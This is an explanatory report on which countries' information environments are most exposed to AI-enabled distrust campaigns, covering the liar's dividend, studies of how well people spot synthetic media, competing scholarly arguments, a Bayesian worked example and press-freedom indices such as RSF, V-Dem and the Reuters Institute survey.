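# Which information environments are most vulnerable to AI-enabled distrust campaigns

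## What a distrust campaign is and how countries' information environments differ

A distrust campaign is an organised effort to make people doubt evidence, the media or public institutions, whether or not they come to believe anything false. Artificial intelligence has made such campaigns cheaper to run, but they existed before it. On 1 October 2017, Spanish police used batons and rubber bullets to stop Catalans from voting in an independence referendum that the courts had ruled illegal. When pictures of injured voters spread online, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded live on Sky News, "I have seen fake photos that date back to 2012." He said he preferred to wait for information that nobody could dispute. *Catalan referendum* (Oppenheim, 2017) also records the reply of the Sky reporter, Mark Stone, who had seen the violence in person.

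Dastis was partly right. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* (2017) checked the pictures using publicly available material. It found that a video said to show police charging voters came from a general strike in 2012, and that someone had pasted an enormous Catalan flag into a photograph of a real confrontation. But many of the most dramatic images were genuine, including one of a woman with a bleeding forehead whose son said police had hit her as she tried to vote. Three weeks later Dastis told the BBC that "many" of the pictures were proven fakes, then retreated to "some" when the interviewer pressed him. By talking about fakes in general, he could cast doubt on all the pictures without calling any particular genuine photograph false. A few interviews by one minister are hardly an organised campaign, but a campaign can have many people make the same general claim.

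Fabricated content and false claims of fakery can both create distrust, and the Catalan pictures illustrate both. Fabricated content is audio, images, video or text that someone has made or altered, now mostly with AI, to pass as a record of something that did not happen. In a false claim of fakery, someone calls genuine evidence fake, AI-generated or staged. The Spanish news site OKdiario made a fairly direct claim of this kind when it wrote that photographs shared by the left-wing leader Pablo Iglesias did not show what had really happened. DFRLab found no copy of any of the photographs from before the day of the vote.

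Dastis was vaguer, and *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) uses his words to illustrate informational uncertainty, a strategy in which a politician suggests that nobody can really know what is true. In another strategy, oppositional rallying, the politician blames enemies for the supposed fake so that supporters unite behind the politician. The paper's example is Jim Fouts, an American mayor who called recordings of his own derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes" although experts had confirmed they were authentic. *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (Goldstein and Lohn, 2024) points out that a supporter or an anonymous account can make the claim instead, which reaches fewer people but does the politician little harm if the lie is exposed.

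### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by falsely calling true evidence about them fake. The law professors Chesney and Citron coined the phrase in *Deep Fakes* (2019). They noticed that teaching the public about convincing fakes also teaches people that any recording might be fake, so the dividend grows as the warnings succeed. They also foresaw a riskier version, in which the liar fabricates a recording that seems to contradict the real one. They thought AI would build on existing distrust, since distrust of traditional news was already mounting in the United States and people were already crying "fake news" instead of making an argument.

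*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses probability to show why a denial becomes more credible as people come to think fabrication is common. Suppose a viewer believes that one in ten damaging recordings of politicians is fabricated. With no other evidence, she should give a denial a 10 per cent chance of being true. If she comes to believe that half are fabricated, that chance rises to 50 per cent, even though the recording is the same. A detector can lower it again. Suppose the detector catches 70 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings. If it clears the recording, then by Bayes's rule the chance that the denial is true falls to 24 per cent.

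That reduction depends on her believing whoever ran the check. If she thinks the laboratory will call evidence genuine whenever its funders want it to, she learns nothing from the verdict and her doubt stays at 50 per cent. A verifier is anyone who publicly judges whether a piece of evidence is genuine, such as a newsroom, fact-checker, court or laboratory. The harm a denial does depends heavily on whether any verifier is able and free to examine the evidence, and on whether the public believes its answer.

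### What AI can now make

AI also makes images harder to verify, because a fully generated picture has no original to find. Chesney and Citron describe a doctored image that appeared to show Emma González, a survivor of the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tearing up the US Constitution. Journalists exposed it quickly, partly because the real image, in which she tears up a shooting target, was already circulating widely. Comparison with the original also exposed the faked Catalan flag. This method doesn't work for a scene that never existed. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) cites an AI image of a badly damaged Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster, which a social media account posted after a minor English earthquake in December 2025. A verifier checking such an image has to find other evidence from the place itself, which takes time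 and access.

Price is no longer much of an obstacle to making synthetic video. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* ranks models that turn a still picture into a video with sound, using blind votes between pairs of clips. In autumn 2026 the top seven were too close to separate. A minute of video cost between $2.55 and $34.12, or about 43 cents to $5.70 for a ten-second clip. The highest-scoring model, MiniMax H3, has open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download it and run it privately. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which covers downloadable models that make video from a written description, the newest entry costs $2.10 a minute.

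Downloadable models matter because commercial services impose some limits. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of short clips of people speaking in public, both real clips and matching ones made by seven generators. The clips from commercial generators leave out official statements because of the platform's restrictions, but the downloadable models produced them without difficulty.

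People often fail to spot AI-generated videos. Shykula and colleagues showed muted five-second clips to about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, who recognised 52.6 per cent of the generated clips. When LTX 2.3, a downloadable model, animated a frame from a real video, viewers called the clip fake 25 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as they did real footage. Most of the automated detectors in the study did little better than guessing.

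Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, used clips of wars, disasters and public emergencies, which are closer to what a campaign would use. Each clip was generated from the first frame of real footage. Reviewers identified 68.6 per cent of the clips from open models and 52.9 per cent of those from closed ones, but only 40.7 per cent of those from Seedance 2.0, a closed model. Seedance 2.0's successor came out in July 2026, and several of today's top-ranked models are newer than any in either study, so current clips are probably harder to spot than those tested.

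How often people reject something real is the more relevant measure for false claims of fakery. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips, half of them real, to 87 people with no professional background in AI or video. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged whether English speech was real or synthetic, and compared the results with those from the same game in 2021.

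| Study | What people judged | Fakes they spotted | Genuine items they called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues, 2025 | Video of film, historical and natural scenes | 57% | 36% |
| Shykula and colleagues, 2026 | Video of people speaking | 53% | 24% |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | Speech | 73% | 27% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | Speech | 71% | 36% |

Viewers called fewer than half of all the clips AI, so the averages do not support Sarfraz and colleagues' conclusion that viewers have a general bias towards assuming that a clip is synthetic. The bias is clear only for natural scenery, where viewers took slightly more than half of the genuine footage for AI. The speech game is better evidence of growing doubt. Over five years, listeners' accuracy on real voices fell by 8.6 percentage points, while their accuracy on fakes barely fell. Some of the drop on real voices may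 come from the 2026 game's newer recordings of real speech, and the players were self-selected.

Voice cloning, which copies a particular person, is more deceptive than synthetic speech in general. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people who listened to 16 excerpts from scam calls did worse than chance at telling AI callers from human ones, and often judged the human callers to be artificial. There is less recent evidence on still images. The safety report compares pictures that leading generators made from the same prompt between 2022 and late 2025, and the later ones are visibly more realistic. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance at recognising AI-generated images,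 audio and text.

All these tests leave out the context people normally use to judge a recording, such as who published it, what other witnesses report, and whether the person in it has a reason to lie. They show that looking and listening closely will no longer tell people much about whether a recording is real. People have to rely instead on the sources around the recording, which differ greatly between countries.

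### Press freedom, pluralism, capture and trust

A country's information environment is the media, platforms, institutions, laws and audience habits through which its people learn about public affairs. Press freedom is journalists' ability to report without censorship, legal threat or violence. Media pluralism is the presence of several independent outlets, with different owners and viewpoints, that people use. Media capture is control of outlets by a government, or by political or business elites allied with it. It can happen without official censorship, for example when a minister's friend buys the main television station. Institutional trust is the share of people who say they trust bodies such as the government, courts, election authorities and the press. Media trust is the same measure for the press alone.

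The number of rival outlets, protection for reporters and public trust in the news do not always go together. One country may have many rival outlets whose reporters face lawsuits and beatings. Another may protect its reporters well but have a public that believes few of them. In a third, nearly everyone may trust the large broadcasters even though the president's friends own all of them. The United States partly fits the second pattern. Its courts protect much false speech to avoid deterring true speech, yet in 2019 Chesney and Citron found distrust of the news deeply rooted there. National averages can also hide political divisions. Goldstein and Lohn note that Americans' trust in particular outlets depends heavily on their politics, so a newsroom that proves a recording genuine may convince some Americans while confirming the suspicions of others.

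Trust is also the hardest of these to read as a good or bad sign, because high trust in a verifier helps people reject a false denial if the verifier is honest but makes them more likely to believe it if the verifier has been captured.

### Three meanings of vulnerability

Calling a country vulnerable to distrust campaigns can mean that a campaign is likely there, that a campaign would substantially change what people believe or do, or that a correction would come late or few people would believe it.

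How likely a politician is to dismiss real evidence as AI-generated depends partly on what they expect to gain. Goldstein and Lohn describe a politician who weighs the chance of exposure, how capable the public thinks AI is, whom voters trust, and the backlash if the lie fails. Many eyewitnesses or a reliable newsroom make the lie riskier. A camera that signed the recording as it was made also makes it riskier, if the public trusts the experts who check the signature.

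In survey experiments, Schiff and colleagues found that American politicians could gain support by falsely claiming that written reports of their scandals were fake. These claims mostly did not work against video, and they generally did not lower trust in the media. A denial can therefore protect the person who makes it without showing up in surveys of trust.

Correcting a fake quickly can lead to mistakes that could make the correction less credible, as happened in the Catalan case. The Spanish fact-checkers Maldito Bulo exposed the pasted flag within an hour and a half. Twitter users shared the correction about 3,700 times and the fake about 12,600 times. Working at that pace, the team also wrongly dated the video of the strike to 2014. DFRLab thought the mistake minor and understandable, but a hostile politician would gladly quote it. Spain at least had people who were free to investigate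 and publish, and foreign reporters who had been at the scene. The case shows how a correction worked, but nobody in these accounts measured how much Dastis's remarks changed Spanish opinion.

A country's existing level of distrust is different from the extra damage that AI does. In 2021, before the current generation of voice tools, listeners in the speech game called more than a quarter of genuine recordings fake. That rate has since risen by 8.6 points, but AI may not account for the whole rise. Dastis did not need AI. A list of the countries where people trust the news least would therefore be a poor guide to where AI does most harm, because people who already disbelieved everything on television can lose little more trust. Researchers disagree about whether a trusting public has more to lose or is better protected. To isolate AI's effect, researchers would need to ask comparable people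 the same questions before and after they encounter convincing fakes, in countries with different kinds of press. The speech game comes closest on timing, but it used only English, and its players were anonymous, so Müller and Choong cannot tell how many took part in both years.

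## Why press freedom, trust and pluralism should matter: the competing arguments

Researchers have taken four conflicting positions on which countries are most vulnerable to distrust campaigns. Some expect the most damage where trust in news is low and the media are weak. Others expect more damage in high-trust countries, because there is more trust to destroy. Researchers who study governments that control the press think the danger lies in people trusting the wrong outlets, and sceptics doubt that AI changes much in any country. Most of these researchers were writing about false content that people come to believe, so their arguments need some adapting to campaigns that aim only to create doubt. All of the arguments depend on why people believe recordings in the first place.

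### Why people believe recordings

The communication researcher Timothy Levine built truth-default theory on the observation that people mostly believe what others tell them. In his account, listeners presume that a message is honest, usually without considering the alternative, until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from a third party. Even then, they do not conclude that the speaker is lying until the evidence passes some threshold, and they may drift back to belief if it never does. Levine considers this habit sensible because most messages are honest and checking them all would be a greater burden than occasionally being deceived.

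A distrust campaign supplies the third-party warning. "That could be AI" gives a viewer a reason to suspect a recording without offering any evidence about it, and the same warning can be applied to any other recording. The theory's implications for different countries are less clear. Where people stopped presuming long ago that the news is honest, the warning has little trust left to undermine, while where they trust a newsroom, its report may be enough to end their suspicion. Levine also worked mainly on how people judge what others say to them, and a recording is a different kind of evidence.

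Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings help keep ordinary testimony honest. Sometimes a recording settles what happened. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, then in 1974 handed over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the investigation, and he resigned within weeks. More often, people speak more carefully in public because someone may be recording. Rini thinks this everyday restraint matters more than the occasional exposure.

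Denying a recording used to be difficult. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her, and released audio after he denied it. He said he could not tell whether the voice was his because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public was unconvinced and he soon resigned. AI voice cloning would make his denial more plausible today.

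Rini uses the term "backstop crisis" for a public dispute over whether an important recording is real. Such a crisis can do harm even if no viewer believes a fake, because people who have seen one apparently authoritative recording reasonably challenged begin to wonder about the next. Most people treat a photograph almost as if they had seen the scene themselves, but they know that a painting is only as accurate as the painter chose to make it. Rini fears that people will come to treat recordings like paintings, trusting them only as much as they trust whoever made them.

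One objection is that people have known for decades that anyone can alter a photograph, and ordinary testimony has survived. Rini replies that moving recordings grip people more than still pictures do, so losing them would be more disorienting. AI also lets a forger respond quickly when challenged. A second recording of the same event used to strongly support a person's story, but it is weaker support if a forger can generate it as easily as the first.

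Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, describes the same loss in terms of information. People have limited time, and Fallis explains in *Seeing is not believing* that video has been the next best thing to being present, a source they could trust without much checking. This was partly because videos were slow and expensive to fake, according to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019). In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), Fallis uses philosopher Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about an event to the extent that receiving it changes the event's probability. For a video, this depends on how probable the video would be if the event had happened, divided by how probable it would be if the event had not. When convincing fakes become common, the second probability rises and the ratio falls. Genuine videos also become less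 informative, because viewers cannot tell them from fakes.

In *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022) compare photographs and videos to the signals animals send one another, and argue that deepfakes may well produce more false alarms while posing a negligible threat to knowledge overall. By contrast, *Real Fakes* describes a harm that surveys of belief would miss, in which a viewer may still believe a genuine video but no longer have good grounds for believing it.

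### Low trust and weak media

Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020), in *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, make the fullest case that distrustful countries are the vulnerable ones. They treat resilience as a property of a whole society and list seven conditions that lower it: political polarisation, populist rhetoric, low trust in the news, weak public broadcasters, audiences scattered across many outlets, a large advertising market and heavy use of social media. Advertising matters because false stories earn money from clicks, and a bigger market offers more clicks.

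Media conditions affect what people see and whom they believe. People who distrust professional news turn to alternative sources, including disinformation sites, and see fewer reports they could check those sources against. Strong public broadcasters give people more hard news, and commercial rivals spend more on original programmes to compete with them. People who know more about a subject are less inclined to believe whatever suits them. Where most of the country follows the same few respected outlets, someone who sees a false story has a good chance of also seeing the correction.

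This argument also applies fairly well to false claims of fakery. When a minister calls genuine footage fake, the public needs much the same things to reject the claim, namely an outlet with the staff to check the footage and a habit of following and believing that outlet. Populist politicians can weaken both by accusing journalists of faking the news. Humprecht and colleagues observe that where such attacks are frequent, people trust traditional media less and use social media more, so they are readier to accept the next accusation.

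Humprecht and colleagues do not include press freedom among their seven conditions. Their study covered only Western democracies, where a newsroom that establishes the truth can normally publish it. They also count trust in the news as a strength throughout, which is reasonable as long as the news deserves that trust. They do not claim that trust guarantees protection, and they mention that disinformation spread easily during Britain's Brexit campaign even though the BBC was widely trusted.

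### What a trusting public can lose

The liar's dividend suggests the opposite ranking, although Chesney and Citron did not compare countries. Falsely calling a recording fake works by lowering belief in it, so the tactic can have the most effect where people would otherwise have believed the recording. The dividend also grows with public awareness of fakes, so a country with good media education and broadcasters that warn about deepfakes could be teaching its citizens to doubt real footage.

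Chesney and Citron expect some news organisations to delay genuine reports of disturbing events for fear that the evidence will turn out to be fake, particularly once activists start using fabricated recordings to trap them. Outlets with strong reputations have the most to lose from such a mistake. A distrust campaign might therefore delay or suppress genuine footage without persuading the public of anything.

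The philosopher Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, takes the idea furthest. Convincing fakes have existed for years and have badly harmed women whose faces were put into pornography, yet he finds no evidence that fakes have swung an election. He cites Ron DeSantis's 2023 campaign, which circulated fabricated pictures of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, a public health official many Republicans disliked. Trump still won the nomination. Cavedon-Taylor suggests that politics in many democracies is already so full of spin and lies that one more dubious picture has little effect on voters, so forgers have little reason to make one. On this view, if reforms made politicians honest, voters would start to believe what they saw, and a good fake could do serious damage.

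He presents this as a possibility that reformers should prepare for, not as a forecast. His argument assumes that voters who come to trust politicians will also come to trust political material in general. He argues that this is plausible but offers no direct evidence. The reverse is also plausible, since people with reliable sources have less need of an anonymous clip. He considers the objection that voters would believe an honest politician who truthfully called a clip fake, which would limit the harm from fabricated content. But if voters got used to accepting denials without question, dishonest politicians would benefit too.

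Trust in the press and trust in politicians affect a country's vulnerability differently. Humprecht and colleagues focus on whether people believe the news, while Cavedon-Taylor focuses on whether they believe politicians and the political material around them. Under both arguments, a country would be fairly safe if its people believed reporters and doubted ministers. A population that believed ministers and doubted reporters would be least able to resist a false denial.

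### Trust in captured media

In *Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies*, Peißker and colleagues revise the list of seven conditions based on the experience of Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. In Poland, the Law and Justice party took over the state broadcaster while in government, and much of the left came to see the channel as an outlet for party propaganda. Viewers who trust such a channel are easier to mislead. A large shared audience helps a country if most people watch an independent channel, but harms it if they watch one that belongs to the government or a friendly oligarch. Even polarisation can be a healthy sign when it comes from citizens protesting against a government that is dismantling the courts.

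Peißker and colleagues conclude that media capture determines whether trust protects people or leaves them vulnerable, and that citizens should be sceptical when the government controls their media. They also add civil society to the framework, meaning the independent associations and movements that can organise against a government.

Scepticism may give less protection than their advice implies. Maxim Alyukov, who studies Russian state media, found that Russians generally distrust regime propaganda and look for bias in it using popular wisdom and personal experience. But according to King's College London's *Authoritarian regimes 'harness distrust towards media and politicians'* (2023), they apply these tools selectively, depending on their political alignment. Relying on these tools undermines the authority of state media in general, but it can make a particular propaganda story more credible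 because the story fits their existing distrust of media and politics.

Political scientist Lisa Wedeen has described how uncertainty served Bashar al-Assad's government during the Syrian uprising. Syrians saw so many contradictory reports and images that many could not tell who had committed a particular atrocity. This gave frightened or undecided people a reason to withhold judgement, which helped the government even when they did not accept its version of events. Chesney and Citron make a related point about authoritarian leaders in general. When the public loses faith in what it sees and hears, the people whose opinions are most prominent gain power, and under a captured press those people are the government and its allies.

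Pluralism matters because distrust is most useful to people under a captured press when it leads them to a better source. A Hungarian who distrusted the public broadcaster under Viktor Orbán could switch to RTL Klub, a foreign-funded channel that regularly emphasised its independence from the government. If a country has no such channel, someone who rejects the official version may have nothing to replace it with. That result is acceptable to a government that mainly wants people to disregard a piece of footage.

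### The case that AI adds little

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argue that the spread of falsehood depends much more on how many people want it and how many see it than on the cost of making it. A great deal of misinformation already online goes unnoticed. A small group of very active users, who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, consumes most of the rest. AI can increase the supply of misinformation, but it doesn't give people more time to consume it. Because most people see far more reliable content than misleading content, AI would have to improve the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance.

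Simon, Altay and Mercier treat the liar's dividend in the same way. They think a denial's success depends more on party loyalty and existing trust in the person making it than on the plausibility of any technology. Trump cast doubt on the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which he boasted about groping women, well before today's tools existed.

The disruption predicted for the 2023 and 2024 elections did not occur. Writing afterwards in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) respond to the worry that realistic fakes will make people doubt everything. They argue that viewers judge a video by its source as well as its appearance. A poor-quality clip shared by the BBC will have far more influence than a polished one from an ordinary account, they say, because people trust the BBC to authenticate it, and AI can hardly manufacture that kind of trust. Growing doubt might even push people towards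 sources they already consider reliable. In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) similarly argues that technical quality is not necessarily what makes visual misinformation believable. AI video has improved greatly since these papers appeared, but that alone does not refute them, because their arguments rest mainly on demand, reach and reputation.

Cavedon-Taylor explains the same quiet elections differently. He thinks existing distrust has hidden the danger, whereas Simon and Altay think the danger was never great. In a country whose citizens trust both their politicians and their news, Cavedon-Taylor would expect fakes to do more damage than elsewhere, while Simon and Altay would expect familiar, trusted sources to contain them.

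The argument from reputation is weaker in countries without a widely trusted outlet. Simon, Altay and Mercier concede that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with rich and competitive media, and that they cannot rule out larger effects elsewhere. Simon and Altay also limit their analysis to broadly democratic systems. They accept that a flood of AI content is worrying when people are very uncertain whom to trust and lack control over what they see, and that it could have more influence where little other information circulates. Those conditions are common in wars and under heavy censorship.

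Much of their evidence is also about persuasion. In field experiments, for example, American campaign advertising had almost no average effect on how people voted. Changing a vote is probably harder than creating doubt, because a doubter does not have to adopt a new belief or abandon a party and can put off deciding.

A more recent exchange is about whether misinformation causes distrust. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, argue that widespread acceptance of misinformation reveals existing mistrust and polarisation. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, reply that the influence runs both ways and that researchers should count indirect effects. If Tay and colleagues are right, a distrust campaign can deepen the distrust that allowed it to work, and repeated campaigns can do more harm than a study of any single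 one would show.

Both positions allow that some countries are more vulnerable than others. Simon, Altay and Mercier note that conspiracy theories are easy to find everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries. They expect countries to differ, and attribute the difference more to politics than to AI.

### A worked example

A small probability model shows where each prediction applies. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose a crowd has come under fire and a video emerges that appears to show officials giving the order. Before seeing it, a viewer thinks there is a 0.30 probability that officials ordered the shooting. If they did, she expects a genuine video of the order to emerge with probability 0.5. If they did not, she thinks a convincing fake would emerge with probability 0.01. Bayes's rule gives her belief after she sees the video:

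(0.30 × 0.5) ÷ (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.01) = 0.150 ÷ 0.157 = 0.96

Now suppose she comes to think that a convincing fake would emerge with probability 0.20:

(0.30 × 0.5) ÷ (0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.150 ÷ 0.290 = 0.52

The ratio that Fallis's argument depends on has dropped from 50 to 2.5, although the video is the same. A campaign could cause this drop without making any fakes, by convincing the viewer that fakes were everywhere.

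Next, a verifier examines the video. The viewer either treats the verifier as 90 per cent accurate on both genuine and fake videos, or ignores it. If she trusts the verifier and it calls the video authentic, her belief becomes:

(0.150 × 0.9) ÷ (0.150 × 0.9 + 0.140 × 0.1) = 0.135 ÷ 0.149 = 0.91

If she trusts the verifier and it calls the video fake, her belief becomes:

(0.150 × 0.1) ÷ (0.150 × 0.1 + 0.140 × 0.9) = 0.015 ÷ 0.141 = 0.11

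Suppose that officials ordered the shooting and the video is genuine. An independent verifier calls the video authentic, and a captured one calls it fake. The table gives the viewer's final belief that officials gave the order.

| | Viewer trusts the verifier | Viewer ignores the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verifier says "authentic" | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| Captured verifier says "fake" | 0.11 | 0.52 |

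With an independent verifier, trust raises the viewer's belief from 0.52 to 0.91, as Humprecht and colleagues would predict. This also fits the claim that AI adds little, because belief ends up at 0.91 instead of 0.96, a small loss in a country where people believe good newsrooms. Limited reach would shrink the effect further. If only one viewer in 20 came to think that fakes were common, average belief before any verdict would fall from 0.96 to 0.93.

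The 0.11 for a viewer who trusts a captured verifier reflects the danger that Peißker and colleagues describe. A viewer who ignores the captured verifier stays at 0.52, so her distrust protects her from the official lie but leaves her as uncertain as a viewer who ignores an honest newsroom. A government facing a damning video would prefer the viewer who trusts the captured verifier, but Wedeen's account of Syria suggests that the two uncertain viewers may serve its purposes well enough.

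The fall from 0.96 to 0.52 illustrates the argument that trusting publics have more to lose. If a new campaign raises someone's estimate of the probability of a fake from 0.20 to 0.25, their confidence falls only from 0.52 to 0.46. A viewer who used to believe recordings loses far more if nobody checks the video. But she recovers most of the loss if a verifier she trusts confirms it, so the size of the initial fall is a poor guide to the final damage.

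The starting probability depends partly on how much viewers trust the officials themselves. Viewers who think well of the government might start at 0.10. After seeing the video, they would move to 0.85 if they thought fakes were rare, but only to 0.22 if they thought fakes were common. Viewers who start at 0.60 would move to 0.99 and 0.79 respectively. In this model, high trust in government makes a false denial more effective, while high trust in an honest press makes it less effective. A single measure of institutional trust that averages the two could hide both effects.

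Verifiers also become more influential as more people think fakes are common. When fakes are rare, belief starts at 0.96, and a trusted captured verifier could lower it only to 0.70, while a trusted independent one could raise it only to 0.99. When fakes are common, belief starts at 0.52, and the captured verifier lowers it to 0.11, while the independent one raises it to 0.91. AI may therefore widen the gap between countries with honest, trusted newsrooms and countries where people trust captured ones, even if it affects initial doubts equally in both.

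The model leaves out partisan motives. Rini expects people to split along party lines over a disputed recording, and Chesney and Citron expect knowledge of fakes to give people an excuse to believe what they prefer. A partisan might think fakes are common only when a video embarrasses her own side, and might trust a newsroom only when its verdict suits her. The same newsroom could then produce 0.91 among some citizens and 0.52 among others.

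It also leaves out fear. Someone living under a repressive government may believe the video but tell a survey that she doubts it. Journalists may know it is genuine but say nothing, which leaves no independent verdict for anyone to trust. Press freedom matters most here, because a free newsroom can still publish evidence for the few people who believe it, while a silenced one leaves even its loyal readers at 0.52.

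The model includes only one video and one verdict, but real campaigns repeat their claims. Simon and Altay report that people are more likely to believe a claim they have heard before, but not when they distrust the source. A state broadcaster that repeated "fake" every evening could push a trusting audience below 0.11. Each public dispute may also raise people's estimate of how common fakes are, making them doubt the next genuine video more than the last.

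## What country indices show

Every year, several organisations estimate how freely verifiers in many countries can work, or how much the public believes them. Reporters Without Borders, V-Dem and the Media Pluralism Monitor focus on the conditions journalists work under, while the Reuters Institute asks audiences whether they trust the news. Researchers have combined such figures to rank countries by structural resilience, which is a country's capacity to limit harm from disinformation, inferred from its politics, media and economy.

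### How the indices work

Reporters Without Borders (RSF) ranks 180 countries and territories in its World Press Freedom Index. Experts assess political, legal, economic and sociocultural conditions and the safety of journalists. Each of these five indicators is scored from 0 to 100 and counts equally towards the total, according to a summary carried by the American local broadcaster WBOC (2026). Norway came top in 2026 with 92.72. RSF (2026) reports that the average score is the lowest in the index's 25 years, and that more than half the world's countries are in its "difficult" or "very serious" categories for the first time. UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, notes in *Press Freedom Index* (2026) that less than 1 per cent of people now live in a country rated "good", down from 20 per cent in 2002.

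The legal indicator fell more than the other four in 2026. This matters for verifiers because a newsroom that has proved a recording genuine may still not publish its finding if a lawsuit could bankrupt it. But a country's total score can hide a legal weakness. Reuters Institute's *Hungary* (2026) gives the country's RSF total as 59.85, down from 62.82 on the previous year's page. That three-point fall could mean that Hungary lost three points on every indicator or 15 points on one. Ranks are even less precise, since they also depend on how other countries scored. Hungary fell from 68th to 74th, and Bulgaria overtook it. That left only Greece and Cyprus below Hungary in the European Union, according to *RSF* (2026) from Telex, an independent Hungarian news site.

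V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) relies on academics who answer about 400 questions about the state of democracy in their country. On the media, they judge how hard the government tries to censor outlets, how far journalists censor themselves, how biased outlets are against the opposition, whether major outlets criticise the government, and how wide a range of political views appears online. The separate question on self-censorship is useful here because governments don't need to ban reports that editors are afraid to run. In the 2019 data, where higher scores mean less self-censorship, Slovakia scored 3.62 and Hungary 1.70. These scores are still informed opinions, and outside experts have little evidence of the stories that editors quietly drop.

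The *Media Pluralism Monitor* goes into more detail but covers only Europe. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) at the European University Institute in Florence works with more than 60 national experts to produce its 31 country reports. The reports assess about 200 variables, grouped into 20 indicators and four areas, and express risk as a percentage. The four areas are fundamental protection, which includes freedom of expression and access to information; market plurality, which covers ownership and competition; political independence, which covers control by politicians; and social inclusiveness, which includes local news, minorities and media literacy.

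CMPF's *Hungary 2026* (2026) puts the overall risk at 75 per cent, and its *France 2026* (2026) puts it at 46 per cent. Each figure is the simple average of four area scores, which are more informative separately. The risk scores for market plurality are fairly close, at 85 per cent for Hungary and 71 per cent for France, but those for political independence are far apart, at 80 and 39 per cent. So France also has a concentrated media market, but its politicians have much less control over what outlets publish. The difference in political independence matters more when a minister falsely claims that something is fake, because a few large newsrooms can still contradict the minister if he does not control them.

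The Hungarian report also describes obstacles to verification. Journalists must pay for official data and cannot request it anonymously, and the government can keep data secret indefinitely if it considers the data relevant to its decisions. A pro-government outlet published parts of a wiretapped conversation between the investigative reporter Szabolcs Panyi and one of his sources. Witnesses who might confirm where and when a video was shot have reason to fear the same treatment. Former employees of the public broadcaster testified that their supervisors ordered them to discredit the opposition. However, the report mostly describes 2025, and Hungarians elected a new government in April 2026.

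None of these three indices measures whether people would believe an honest newsroom. The annual *Digital News Report* from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at Oxford, comes closer. Its online survey covered 48 markets in 2026. The report's main trust figure is the share of people who say they can trust most news most of the time. The average was 37 per cent. Hungary was lowest at 17 per cent, just below Greece at 18, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. Respondents also rate around 15 popular brands in their country from 0 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counts as trust.

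Hungary's 17 per cent figure for trust in news can be misleading without the ratings for individual brands. Hungarians gave their highest trust to independent outlets and their lowest to those aligned with Orbán's government, including the public broadcaster. According to the Reuters Institute, that government controlled more than 80 per cent of the media, so low trust in "the news" was partly an accurate judgement about who owned it. Hungarians also funded independent outlets through the tax system. Taxpayers can assign 1 per cent of their income tax to a civic group, and the news site Telex and the YouTube channel Partizán received more of these donations than any other group. A large minority could therefore still believe Telex if it authenticated a recording.

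### Comparing countries

The countries in the table differ widely in how freely a verifier could work. The ranks come from the 2026 RSF index, and the last column gives other recent data. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN, 2026) reports Argentina's fall. The figures for Niger and Russia come from CBS News' *Press freedom worldwide is at lowest level in 25 years* (2026), and the trust figures for Greece and Ireland come from iMEdD, a Greek journalism organisation.

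| Country | RSF rank of 180, 2026 | Other recent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | First for the tenth year running |
| Ireland | 7 | Trust in news fell 9 points in a year |
| United States | 64 | Fell 7 places in a year |
| Hungary | 74 | Trust in news 17%, pluralism risk 75% |
| Greece | Below Hungary | Trust in news 18% |
| Argentina | 98 | Fell 69 places in four years |
| Niger | 120 | Fell 37 places in a year |
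| Russia | 172 | Only eight countries rank lower |

Press freedom does not guarantee trust. Ireland's journalists are among the freest in the world, yet public trust in their work dropped sharply within a year. Only the Philippines had a larger fall, of ten points. The *Digital News Report* attributes such falls mainly to general worry about the information environment and partly to wider distrust of institutions, more than to anger at particular news brands. It also links them to the growing use of social media, video platforms and AI chatbots for news, which audiences trust less than traditional outlets. These findings are consistent with AI increasing doubt, but the survey cannot separate AI from the other causes.

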